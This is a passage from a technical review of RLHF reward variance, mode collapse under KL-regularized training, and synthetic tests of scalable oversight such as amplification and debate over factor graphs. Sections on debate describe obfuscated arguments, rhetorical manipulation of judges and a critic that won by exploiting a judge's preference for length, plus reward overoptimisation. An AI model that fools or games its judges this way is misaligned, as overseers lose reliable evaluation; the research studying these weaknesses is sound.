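Razin and colleagues' compressed reward, which ranked every pair correctly but led to slow training, shows that RLHF can also fail for a reason unrelated to the reward model's accuracy. Their theory explains the slowness through reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores on the policy's own outputs. For any policy that generates tokens in the usual way, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

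(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores.

To prove that a less accurate reward can work faster, they also had to show that training on it finishes quickly, which is very difficult for a neural network. They used a table with one logit per output instead, and assumed exact gradients and very small steps. Without a KL penalty, an output's logit then changes at the rate

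π(y) × [r(y) − average r],

where r is the reward model's score. The logit hardly moves if the output is improbable or its score is close to the average.

For example, suppose a reward model gives each ten-bit string a score of 0.96 + 0.04q, except that the worst string, which has the defect and no merits, gets −1. The scores have the same range as true quality and rank every pair correctly, so best-of-n behaves exactly as it would with true quality. But nearly all the scores are between 0.93 and 1, and in a table with a uniform base policy, average quality initially rises 13 times more slowly than when training on true quality. Rescaling the scores to the same standard deviation as true quality reduces this factor to three.

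Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward that ranks almost every pair wrongly can still train a table policy quickly if it scores one good output much higher than everything else. On 1,024 strings, such a reward could rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly. However, the guaranteed training time is inversely proportional to that output's initial probability. This time is manageable for 1,024 equally likely strings, but a specific long text usually has such a low initial probability that the guaranteed time is too long to be useful.

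A table is a very unusual policy because learning about one output gives no information about the others. Replacing it with a policy that has one logit per bit lets each update affect many strings at once. At the same learning rate, training on true quality then starts about 210 times faster. Even with these shared parameters, the reward with bunched scores slows training by a factor of 17 in this example because its variance is low.

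Exact gradients leave out sampling, which can change the result in either direction. Small batches add noise, but some algorithms, including the usual form of GRPO, divide the scores in each group by their standard deviation. The worst string is absent from 94% of groups of 64 coin-flip strings, and in those groups this rescaling completely undoes the bunching. An experiment with exact gradients might therefore exaggerate the problem for these algorithms.

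Razin and colleagues ran language-model experiments that included both sampling and shared parameters. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on several rewards, which they put on a common scale, and used ArmoRM as the ground truth. The trained reward models differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own outputs.

| Reward | Variance on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
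|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations cover only a handful of rewards, and the negative sign for accuracy depends partly on including the compressed reward.

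For the first couple of passes, training on one of the reward models raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but this lead was temporary. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse, as in the overoptimisation curves described earlier. A comparison that stops early can therefore favour a reward that would do worse in a longer run. More accurate rewards generally needed less KL divergence to reach the same true reward.

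Variance also depends on the policy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between initial policies. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, so true reward didn't rise accordingly.

These experiments support the link between low variance and slow training beyond tabular policies. They don't test the stronger claim that a reward can be wrong about almost every pair and still work well, because even the least accurate trained model ranked 58.7% of pairs correctly. The only evidence for that claim is the proof for tabular policies with exact gradients.

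## Telling a bad objective from a limited model

A trained policy can be poor because the objective has a poor optimum, because the model class contains nothing close to that optimum, or because the optimiser missed the best policy in the class. An experimenter can rarely tell which from the trained policy alone. With a complete list of outputs, they can compute the objective's tilted optimum and the best policy in the class, and compare both with the trained policy.

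More training cannot remove the gap in objective value between the tilted optimum and the best policy in the class. Any further shortfall in the trained policy is due to the optimiser.

For example, at β = 0.25 the tilted optimum for the ten-bit quality function has an objective value of 0.616. A model that chooses each bit independently can represent the merits perfectly, but it can only reduce the defect, six ones at the end, by making ones rarer in each of those positions. The best such policy makes each of the last six bits a one 47.6% of the time and reaches 0.607. If training stops at 0.590, the model class accounts for 0.009 of the shortfall and the optimiser for 0.017. The small loss due to the model class comes with a large increase in defects, from once in 3,400 outputs under the tilted optimum to once in 86 under the best independent policy.

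This comparison is irrelevant if the tilted optimum is itself a bad policy, as it was at small β with the earlier proxy that rewarded the defect.

An experimenter can show that the optimiser is at fault by finding any policy in the class with a higher objective value than the trained one. Showing that the class is at fault takes more work, because it requires finding the best policy in the class or a bound on its value. The best policy can be hard to find because the search may have many local optima.

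### A model that can't link the first token to the last

Dymetman ran an experiment of this kind on his 27 three-token sequences, nine of which are valid because their first and last tokens match. A natural goal is the filtered base policy, which is the base policy restricted to valid outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. One can sample from it by drawing from the base policy until the verifier accepts. Of all policies that produce only valid outputs, it has the lowest KL divergence from the base policy. That divergence is minus the natural log of the probability that the base policy produces a valid output, or about 1.05 nats when that probability is 0.35.

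As β shrinks, the tilted optimum approaches the filtered base policy. At β = 0.2, only 1.2% of the optimum's outputs are invalid, and the valid ones have the same relative proportions as in the base policy. An unrestricted model with a perfect optimiser would therefore keep all nine valid sequences.

Dymetman trained a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The model generates the third token without information about the first, so it can't represent the filtered base policy. For each β, Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent with exact gradients.

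| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As β shrank, validity approached 1 and entropy fell from about 3.1 nats, close to the base policy's, to 0.04. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) counts only a loss of variety among correct outputs as mode collapse, not a shift of probability from wrong outputs to right ones. The filtered base policy has an entropy of about 2.0 nats, so removing invalid sequences alone would account for a harmless drop of roughly 1.1 nats, and the remaining 2.0 nats are mode collapse.

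Dymetman also measured total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy into another. The trained policy's distance from the filtered base policy settled near 0.67, although a search of the bigram class found a policy at about 0.37. He concludes that a bigram policy could have done much better. However, the policy at 0.37 has far lower validity than the trained one, so at a small enough β its objective value is lower too. Its smaller distance therefore doesn't show that the optimiser failed.

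The mechanism follows from an identity for any two policies π and π′:

objective(π′) − objective(π) = [validity(π′) − validity(π)] − β[KL(π′) − KL(π)],

where both KL divergences are from the base policy. At β = 0.5, an extra percentage point of validity makes up for only 0.02 nats of extra divergence. At β = 0.01, it makes up for a full nat. As β shrinks, the best policies in the class are therefore those with the highest validity, even if they produce very few different outputs.

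A bigram policy that always produces valid sequences can produce at most three different ones. If the same middle token could follow two different first tokens, the last token would sometimes fail to match the first. Each middle token can therefore follow only one first token, and there are only three middle tokens. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 are one such set. The published results imply that the filtered base policy gives these three about 51% of its probability, and 000 alone about 33%. These shares are enough to calculate the comparison that the paper leaves out.

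| Policy | Sequences | KL from base (nats) | Distance from filtered base policy | Objective at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered base policy | 9 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.948 |
| 000, 111 and 222, in base proportions | 3 | 1.72 | 0.49 | 0.914 |
| 000 only | 1 | 2.16 | 0.67 | 0.892 |

A bigram model can approximate either of the last two policies arbitrarily closely. Both produce only valid sequences, so the validity terms in the identity cancel, and the three-sequence policy has the higher objective value at every β because its divergence is lower. Training nearly reached this policy at β = 0.2 but collapsed to 000 at smaller values. The limited model therefore explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but the further fall to one is a failure of optimisation. Dymetman presents the whole collapse as an illustration of what a limited model does, which overstates the model's role.

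The optimiser's mistake would be easy to miss because both policies earn full reward and, at β = 0.01, their objective values differ by only 0.004.

### Collapse in a model that can represent the answer

A control experiment supports the same conclusion. Dymetman replaced the bigram model with one whose third token depends on both earlier tokens, so that the model class contains the filtered base policy. Training with exact gradients still collapsed at small β, but starting from the solution for a moderate β made the collapse much milder. The objective and the model class were the same in both runs, so only the path of training can explain the difference. He reports this control in a short remark, without figures.

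He argues that the steep early gain in validity pushes the policy towards a single output before it can get near the filtered base policy. The simplest case is a table policy trained without a KL penalty. Suppose two valid outputs have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and all other outputs are invalid. The logits of the valid outputs rise in proportion to their probabilities, at rates of 0.14 and 0.07, so training increasingly favours the more likely output even though both earn the same reward.

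The KL penalty works against this drift, but very weakly once an output has become rare. Suppose the two outputs each had a probability of 10% under the base policy and have drifted to 99.9% and 0.1%. Their logits are now 6.9 apart. At β = 0.01, another 8,000 steps at Dymetman's learning rate of 0.1 would narrow that gap by only about 0.1.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it. When the reward comes from a verifier, though, all policies that always produce valid outputs have the same expected reward. The objective permits collapse, but the gradient steps determine which of these policies training reaches.

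Dymetman repeated the bigram experiment with eight random base policies, whose validity ranged from 0.25 to 0.42. At β = 0.02, validity after training averaged 0.996, and distance from the filtered base policy averaged 0.70 ± 0.09. The bigram policies closest to the filtered base policy had an average distance of 0.36. Entropy averaged 0.23 nats with a spread of 0.27, so some runs must have kept more variety than others. All eight runs show the collapse, but its extent depends on the base policy.

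### Loss of diversity in large models

Large models trained on verifiable rewards often get better at answering correctly on the first try but worse at finding a correct answer when given many tries. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to the objective. When two correct answers earn the same reward, the tilted optimum keeps the ratio between their base probabilities at every β. If the base policy makes one answer 15 times as likely as the other, so does the optimum. They call a policy diverse only if all good outputs are likely, so even perfect training can fail to produce a diverse policy. They propose changing the rewards of good outputs to cancel the differences in base probability, which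 makes all of them equally likely at the optimum.

This argument explains why rare correct answers stay rare, but not why they became rarer relative to other correct answers in the 27-sequence experiment. The objective can cause this relative decline too if rewards are unequal. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by more than 10^43.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides evidence against the optimiser, or at least against long training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems without a KL penalty. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average accuracy (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The models after five and twenty passes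 belong to the same class, so that class contains a policy with almost the same accuracy as the later model and better coverage, and a limited model can't explain the loss. However, an objective without a KL penalty gives no credit for coverage, so this comparison doesn't separate the objective from the optimiser.

Chen and colleagues trace the loss to training on problems the model can already solve. Training sampled eight answers per problem. A model that is right one time in eight will almost certainly succeed within 256 tries, so more training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. It does keep concentrating probability on the most common correct answers. When the team trained only on problems the model failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They tested only models of about this size on one training set.

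In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) studied a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each proof. After GRPO without a KL penalty, the model did much better than its base model with one attempt per problem, but worse with 16. On one problem, the trained model produced 16 identical proofs. Training with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) preserved more coverage, meaning the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts.

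They also trained the model directly towards the filtered base policy. The usual KL divergence is infinite for any policy that gives invalid outputs some probability, so they used a family of divergences instead. One end of the family is close to the usual KL. It averages over the model's own outputs, so it barely penalizes the model for forgetting a proof. The other end is forward KL, which averages over the filtered base policy's outputs and becomes very large if the model gives any of them very little probability. Training near the forward end gave the best pass@256 but lower first-try accuracy, while training near the usual KL gave results similar to GRPO's.

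Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target didn't cause the loss of diversity. They leave open whether different divergences lead training along different paths or have different best policies within the model class. To test this, they propose starting training near forward KL and moving gradually towards the usual KL. If the final model is more diverse than one trained near the usual KL from the start, the path matters. If coverage is the same, the limits of the model class probably matter more.

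Mazes allow a cleaner measurement than mathematics because researchers can identify the invalid moves. *BODHI* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained by reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate another model. The reinforcement-learning version was more accurate, but it did worse than the imitation version when the researchers blocked invalid moves. Blocking removes the advantage of learning to avoid those moves, so the result is consistent with the reinforcement-learning version having less variety among its valid paths.

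Verifiable rewards aren't the only cause of lost diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Only supervised fine-tuning, which uses no verifier, removed more in a single stage. Within reinforcement learning, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists other possible causes, including PPO's limits on policy updates, the model's architecture, and gradual degradation of the training target. The 27-sequence experiment had neither PPO's limits nor sampling noise, so it shows that collapse can happen without them, but not that they are harmless in large models.

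The role of the model class is the least certain part. The bigram model can't see the first token, but a transformer can use the whole prefix, so it has no directly equivalent limitation. Dymetman cites proofs that no standard autoregressive model can represent some filtered policies, but nobody has shown that the filtered policies for mathematics problems are among them. He also claims that a small β drives limited models to collapse, but he describes this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Nobody can compute the best policy that a seven-billion-parameter network can represent. Researchers can rule out the model class as the cause by finding a better policy within it, such as an earlier checkpoint, but failing to find one doesn't show that the class is the cause.

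## Testing oversight when the judge cannot see everything

The supervisors described so far worked alone, so they had no way to find a defect they couldn't read. Scalable oversight methods give a judge help, usually from other AI systems, with work that is too large or difficult to evaluate alone. These methods are hard to test on the work they are meant for, because nobody knows the right answers. Experimenters can instead use a synthetic problem, where they know the answer and let the judge see only part of the problem.

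### Amplification on algorithmic tasks

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) took this approach with five algorithmic tasks. Its method, iterated amplification, is meant for questions that an expert can't answer directly but can split into easier ones. The expert puts the easier questions to a model and combines its answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, so the expert can use it for harder questions.

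One task uses a rule that replaces each of 64 items with another, never using the same replacement twice. The model has to work out what an item becomes after k applications of the rule, for k up to 63. There are about 10^89 such rules, too many to list, but a short loop finds the right answer to any one question.

The expert was a hand-written program that could look up only single applications of the rule. To apply the rule ten times, it queried the model for the result of five applications, then queried it again for five more starting from that result. The model's answers were random at first, but it soon learned to apply the rule two or three times, because the program could work out those answers by look-up alone. Those answers then helped the model learn four to seven applications, and so on. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and finding a variable's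 value from a list of assignments.

The researchers compared this model with one trained on the true answers. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly, with about twice the computation per question. Training on true answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, because a second network learned to imitate the program and was then used in its place.

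Since the model learns from its own earlier answers, mistakes could have built up. If it is right 99% of the time at k = 31, combining two such answers gives the right result for k = 62 only about 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a slight loss of accuracy at each level, but not enough to stop learning. This is good evidence that the training process can be stable. However, a program with a suitable rule for each task split the problems, so the experiment provides no evidence that people can split real problems this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

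*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a contest between players of unequal ability. Its researchers also started with a synthetic problem, checking the model on a modified version of the game Nim before applying it to four oversight games. One was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them.

### Truth from a factor graph

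Researchers can score a debate between language models only if they know the right answer, and debate rules that work on questions with known answers may fail on larger ones. Synthetic scalable oversight, a technique proposed in 2026, is meant to test debate rules and other oversight protocols on problems of any size. It replaces the content of an argument with a random graph and the language models with tiny networks.

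The graph is a factor graph, which describes how true-or-false claims affect one another. Each factor gives a weight to every combination of truth values for one or more claims. The probability of a complete set of truth values is proportional to the product of its weights. In the proposed debate environment, the factors are the judge's opinions, for example that one claim is probably true or that it supports another.

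At the start, the judge sees only one claim, the target. One debater defends it and the other attacks it, and they take turns revealing more claims. The judge computes the target's probability from the factors whose claims are all visible, and this probability determines the debaters' rewards. The ground truth is the probability the judge would compute from the whole graph. The error is the difference between the ground truth and the judge's probability when fully trained debaters play.

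Suppose the target claim is that a program is correct, and the other two claims are that it passed its tests and that the test log comes from an older version.

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Passed its tests | 3 if true, 1 if false |
| Correct, and passed its tests | 4 if both are true or both false, 1 otherwise |
| Old log | 9 if true, 1 if false |
| Passed its tests, and old log | 9 if exactly one is true, 1 otherwise |

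When the defender reveals the test result, the judge can see two claims, which have four possible combinations. Their weights are 3 × 4 = 12 for correct and passed, 1 for correct and failed, 3 for incorrect and passed, and 4 for incorrect and failed. The combinations in which the program is correct have a total weight of 13 out of 20, so the probability that it is correct is 0.65. If the critic then reveals the log, there are eight combinations, and those in which the program is correct have a total weight of 298 out of 680, so the probability falls to about 0.44.

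| Claims the judge can see | Probability that the program is correct | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.500 | 0.062 |
| Target and test result | 0.650 | 0.212 |
| Target and old log | 0.500 | 0.062 |
| All three | 0.438 | 0 |

If only the defender may speak, the judge's estimate is on the wrong side of one half. If each debater must reveal one claim, the judge sees everything and the error is zero.

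The error can return if debaters are allowed to pass. The defender does better by hiding the test result, because the critic would respond by revealing the log. The critic can't gain by revealing just one claim, since the log affects the target only through the test result. The debate ends at 0.5. If each debater gets a second turn, the critic can reveal both claims and remove the error.

Larger graphs have too many combinations to list. A chain of 1,000 claims has about 10^301, but dynamic programming finds the target's probability with a few thousand multiplications. The same technique works on any graph without loops, as long as each factor involves only a few claims. With many loops, exact calculation can become infeasible, and the experimenter then has to estimate the probability by sampling. The experimenter can also draw a truth value for every claim when generating the graph and hide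 these values from the agents, so that the answer is known at any size.

### The theorem-proving environment

The environment built so far for the proposal simulates theorem proving, using hidden truth values of this kind. The theorems are linked in a graph, and each link specifies how much a proof of one theorem helps in proving or disproving another. Some theorems are targets. Each agent sees a limited number of theorems at a time. It can try to prove or disprove a theorem, propose new ones, or estimate whether one is true. It can also publish its results and send signals that affect rewards. The environment uses the graph to simulate the results of these actions, so the agents don't need to understand mathematics or language. The agents had fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and dozens of training runs took minutes on a machine with eight graphics processors.

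The purpose was to compare reward mechanisms, which decide what each agent earns for its contributions. An evolutionary search tried about 4,000 mechanisms, each represented by a network with fewer than 500 parameters, and scored them by how many targets their agents solved and how soon. The best one beat three hand-made mechanisms: a shared reward for each solved target, a prediction market, and a reward for proving any statement.

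Picking the highest-scoring mechanism from so many candidates exaggerates its lead over the rest. If 4,000 mechanisms were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would typically be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. A fair comparison would rerun the winner on new graphs with newly trained agents. The winning mechanism may also be hard to interpret, and the researchers haven't yet tried to work out what it rewards.

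This environment tests coordination more than oversight. It is modelled on mathematics in Lean, where software checks every proof, so an agent can't earn a reward by persuading a judge that a false proof is valid. Success here is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism would reward honesty in a debate.

*Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents* (Constantine, Pan and Ganesh) reports preliminary experiments with a market among real language-model agents. If someone also ran the rival reward mechanisms with the same agents, the results could provide an outside check on the synthetic ranking.

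### Debaters who know every argument

The debate environments are still proposals. In one, debaters could attach signals to each claim, such as a probability or an objection. A small network would turn these signals into rewards and choose a limited number of claims for the judge to assess. An automatic search would then look for the debate rules that produce the smallest error.

In the simplest proposed version, both debaters know every claim and have unlimited computing power, so this version leaves out a known weakness of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which one debater splits a problem into parts and answers exactly one wrongly, but neither debater can feasibly work out which. If the other debater must pick one of 100 parts to challenge, a guess finds the mistake 1% of the time. In that paper's protocol, the other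 debater instead assigns a probability to each part.

A synthetic test of this protocol would need debaters with limited abilities. The proposal suggests making some claims harder to think of unless a debater already knows related ones. That would be more realistic, but it wouldn't capture obfuscated arguments, where both debaters can see the wrong claim and still can't tell that it is wrong.

### When the fully informed judge is wrong

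Treating the judge's full conclusion as the truth assumes that a judge who has heard everything makes no mistakes. If the judge in the three-claim example doesn't realise that an old log casts doubt on the test result, the last factor has a weight of 1 in every case, and the judge's full conclusion is 0.65. A debate that reveals all three claims then has no error by the proposed measure, even though the judge's conclusion is 0.212 above the correct probability of 0.438.

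Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that many alignment research tasks lack clear criteria and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. For such tasks, it would be better to give the world and the judge separate factors. The experimenter could then measure how far a debate falls short of the judge's full conclusion, and how far that conclusion is from the truth. Better debate rules might shrink the first gap, but shrinking the second requires a better judge.

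*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* analyses debates in which the judge is wrong on a fraction ε of questions. With unlimited computing power on both sides, the defender wins exactly when some argument survives errors on that fraction. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. In a synthetic graph, the experimenter can set ε and see how quickly a protocol gets worse as ε increases, but ε for real people remains unknown.

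Another proposed environment, for debates about experiments, scores predictions against simulated outcomes rather than against the judge's full conclusion. But it draws those outcomes from the same graph as the arguments, so the arguments taken together always give the right odds.

The simple model also assumes that the verdict depends only on which claims the judge has seen. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical manipulation shifted people's verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, although the underlying evidence was the same.

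Language-model judges have similar weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long arguments and won almost every time because the judge preferred length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. A synthetic test whose judge only multiplies factors would have missed the problem, because that judge has no preference for length.

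### How the choice of graphs affects the result

Adding one claim to the earlier example changes how well a debate works. Suppose a fourth claim, that a clock error gave the log the wrong date, counters the old-log claim. It has the same weights as that claim, and the factor connecting the two is 9 if exactly one is true and 1 otherwise. The full graph gives the program a 0.582 probability of being correct. With one turn each, the defender still does better to withhold the test result, because it would have no turn left to answer the critic. The debate ends at 0.5, an error of 0.082. With two turns each, it reaches 0.582. How much extra rounds help therefore depends on how long the generator's chains of rebuttals are.

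Evidence from language models on this point is mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the rebuttal rounds from debates about code and logic puzzles and found no measurable change in the judge's performance. Kenton and colleagues, who trained their debaters, found that an extra round could compensate for a weaker judge.

A generator also has to include useless claims. The theorem-proving environment builds its graphs by adding links preferentially to theorems that already have many, so a few become central. Fitting these graphs to mathlib, a large library of Lean proofs, could make them more realistic, but mathlib's editors leave out pointless theorems and duplicate proofs. If the synthetic graphs also contained only worthwhile theorems, rewarding agents for every proof would look like a good mechanism. That mechanism's poor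 result in the comparison therefore depends partly on how many useless theorems the researchers included.

A generator might also omit shared sources. Suppose each of five reports, taken alone, triples the odds that the target is true. Five independent reports would raise even odds to 243 to 1, or 99.6%. If all five repeat the same source, the odds should be only 3 to 1, or 75%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate and similar protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Tests using a generator that never produces shared sources would not reveal this weakness.

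### Matching results from language models

The researchers behind the synthetic approach think the most important next step is checking whether a synthetic debate environment ranks protocols in the same order as experiments with language models do on questions with known answers. They haven't run this test yet.

That order is unsettled. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, complain that the field has no systematic way to compare protocols and that experiments on debate don't generalise to other methods. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, in which one system tries to convince the judge, and with a judge who answers alone. Elasky and colleagues describe debate's gains over consultancy in that study as fairly small.

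In their own experiments, debate raised a measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of five pairs of debater and judge models, and made no difference for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A synthetic environment would have to represent both conditions, but the simplest proposal gives every critic complete knowledge.

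The ranking of oversight methods may also depend on when training stops. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate training reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Debate took longer to reach its peak but then held it, while accuracy without a critic declined.

Human experiments can also mislead when the evaluators know things the models don't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols seemed to succeed, and found that such knowledge probably explained part of the success. A synthetic environment could reproduce this result only if its judge also started with some of the relevant claims.

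Agreement on a single comparison would be weak evidence, because a random guess about which of two protocols is better would be right half the time. Predicting which of the five model pairs benefit from debate would be a harder test, because it has 32 possible answers.

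## How synthetic quality differs from natural quality, and how to check a result

Rankings from any synthetic test, not only tests of debate, may not carry over to real work. This can happen when the formula leaves out a feature of natural quality that the result depends on. Five such features seem most likely to matter.

### What the formula leaves out

A quality function returns one number, but people judge a text by several standards and weigh them differently. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, varies answers along five axes of style alone: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Without an agreed way to combine the standards, there may be no fact about which of two methods is better. On the ten-bit strings, the tilted optimum had slightly higher average quality than best-of-4 at equal KL divergence, but it produced the defect far more often.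 A reader who gave the defect 100 times its weight in the formula would prefer best-of-4.

Quality also depends on context. An explanation that suits a doctor may be useless to a patient. The ten-bit example has only one prompt, so it can't show whether a reward model correctly applies what it learned from one prompt to another. Experimenters could therefore greatly underestimate how many labels a method needs. They can easily add some context, for instance with two extra bits that represent the prompt and determine which merits count.

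A pretrained model has already learned a lot about natural quality, unlike a policy with random logits, which starts with no information about a synthetic function. This difference could overturn conclusions about how hard good outputs are to find. Pretraining can also contaminate a test. Chen and colleagues, who tested language models on Ehrlich functions, think pretraining data almost certainly includes the older standard test functions and their solutions. In *Diffusion Large Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026), the prompt for a DNA task names the protein that the DNA should bind, so a model might use biology learned in pretraining as well as the scores it has seen. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) avoids this problem by training models from scratch on synthetic data, so the experimenter also controls the pretraining. It studies emergent misalignment,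 in which bad behaviour trained on a narrow task spreads to unrelated tasks, and reports the same qualitative pattern as in natural language.

An experimenter who writes a flawed proxy knows where the flaw is, but natural proxies go wrong in ways nobody planned. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories that a language-model judge would prefer to human ones. More than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The team noticed because they had another model label every story on 15 features of style. A remedy that works on a planted flaw, such as an audit that looks for six ones at the end of a string, may do nothing about an unplanned flaw like this.

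Finally, good natural outputs are a tiny share of all possible outputs, whereas about 6% of the ten-bit strings are perfect, so best-of-64 will almost always include one. If the base policy produced a good output once in a billion draws, best-of-64 would be nearly useless, and a method that could build on partly good outputs might easily outperform it.

### Repeating a gold-model experiment with another judge

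The most direct test of the size of the gap would be to run the same comparison twice, once with a synthetic ground truth and once with human raters, but such evidence is scarce. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to this test. Its method, BSPO, estimates how likely each next token is in the reward model's training data. When the policy chooses a token with an estimated probability below one in 10,000, BSPO treats that choice as the worst possible, which keeps the policy near text that the reward model can evaluate.

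In the main experiments, an eight-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons, and proxies of three sizes learned from those labels. BSPO reached the highest gold score at every proxy size, while most of the five other methods overoptimised.

The team then repeated part of the test in what they call a non-synthetic setting. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and asked GPT-4o to compare the policies' answers. They describe the outcome as human evaluation, but GPT-4o judged the answers in place of humans, and a language model also produced UltraFeedback's ratings. The table shows how often each policy beat the initial model. WCO is a conservative method that trains several reward models and uses the lowest of their scores.

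| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| WCO | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO came first again, and PPO seems to rise slightly and then fall, as it would under overoptimisation. The evidence for PPO's decline is weaker than Dai and colleagues suggest by calling it severe. Nearly all the published win rates are multiples of 1/504, which suggests a test set of about 250 prompts and a standard error of two to three percentage points. In a direct comparison, the later PPO model beat the earlier one 47.4% of the time, about one standard error below 50%. BSPO's lead over the initial model is much too large to be chance.

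With three methods, the same one would come first in both tests a third of the time by chance, so the agreement is only mildly encouraging. Dai and colleagues also point out that human preferences vary more than a model's scores, so a test with people would need more comparisons and might produce a different result.

Damani and colleagues used a small Gemini model to judge stories during training, then GPT-5.5 with a different prompt to judge the final ones. The gains from training remained under the new judge. But reinforcement learning on the judge's preferences alone still had the highest win rate, despite producing gloomy stories, so switching language models didn't expose the flaw. *RMGAP* has a similar limitation because language models wrote both its queries and its answers, and nobody has checked whether reward models would rank the same way on text written by people.

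### Natural functions that laboratories have measured in full

The closest thing to a natural quality function that a computer can enumerate comes from biology. For some kinds of short sequences, laboratories have measured how well all or nearly all possible versions bind to other molecules. Nobody designed these functions, but they describe molecular binding, not text quality.

Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, varied four positions in a protein called GB1. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there are 160,000 variants. A variant's fitness score reflects how stably it folds and how well it binds to an antibody. According to the review *How far can you go?*, only 2.4% of variants beat the natural version, and the best is nearly nine times fitter. None of the 15 best has the natural amino acid at any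 of the four positions. If a base policy mostly produced close relatives of the natural protein, a KL penalty would make these variants harder to reach.

Strong interactions block many direct routes to better variants, because two changes that help together are harmful separately, like switching to American spelling in only half of an answer. Detours can get around some of these blocks. However, these four positions aren't typical. *Bayesian optimization with evolutionary and structure-based regularization for directed protein evolution* notes that they take part in 12 of the protein's 20 strongest pairwise interactions. The experiment also missed 6.6% of the values in the list, and a regression model filled them in, as *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* explains.

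The number of variants falls roughly exponentially as fitness rises above the natural level. Aouad and colleagues assumed normally distributed quality, for which the best of M outputs improves with the square root of ln M. With an exponential tail, it improves with ln M, so extra samples stay useful for longer. But taking the logarithm of fitness would change the tail, and the biology doesn't determine which scale is right for a reward.

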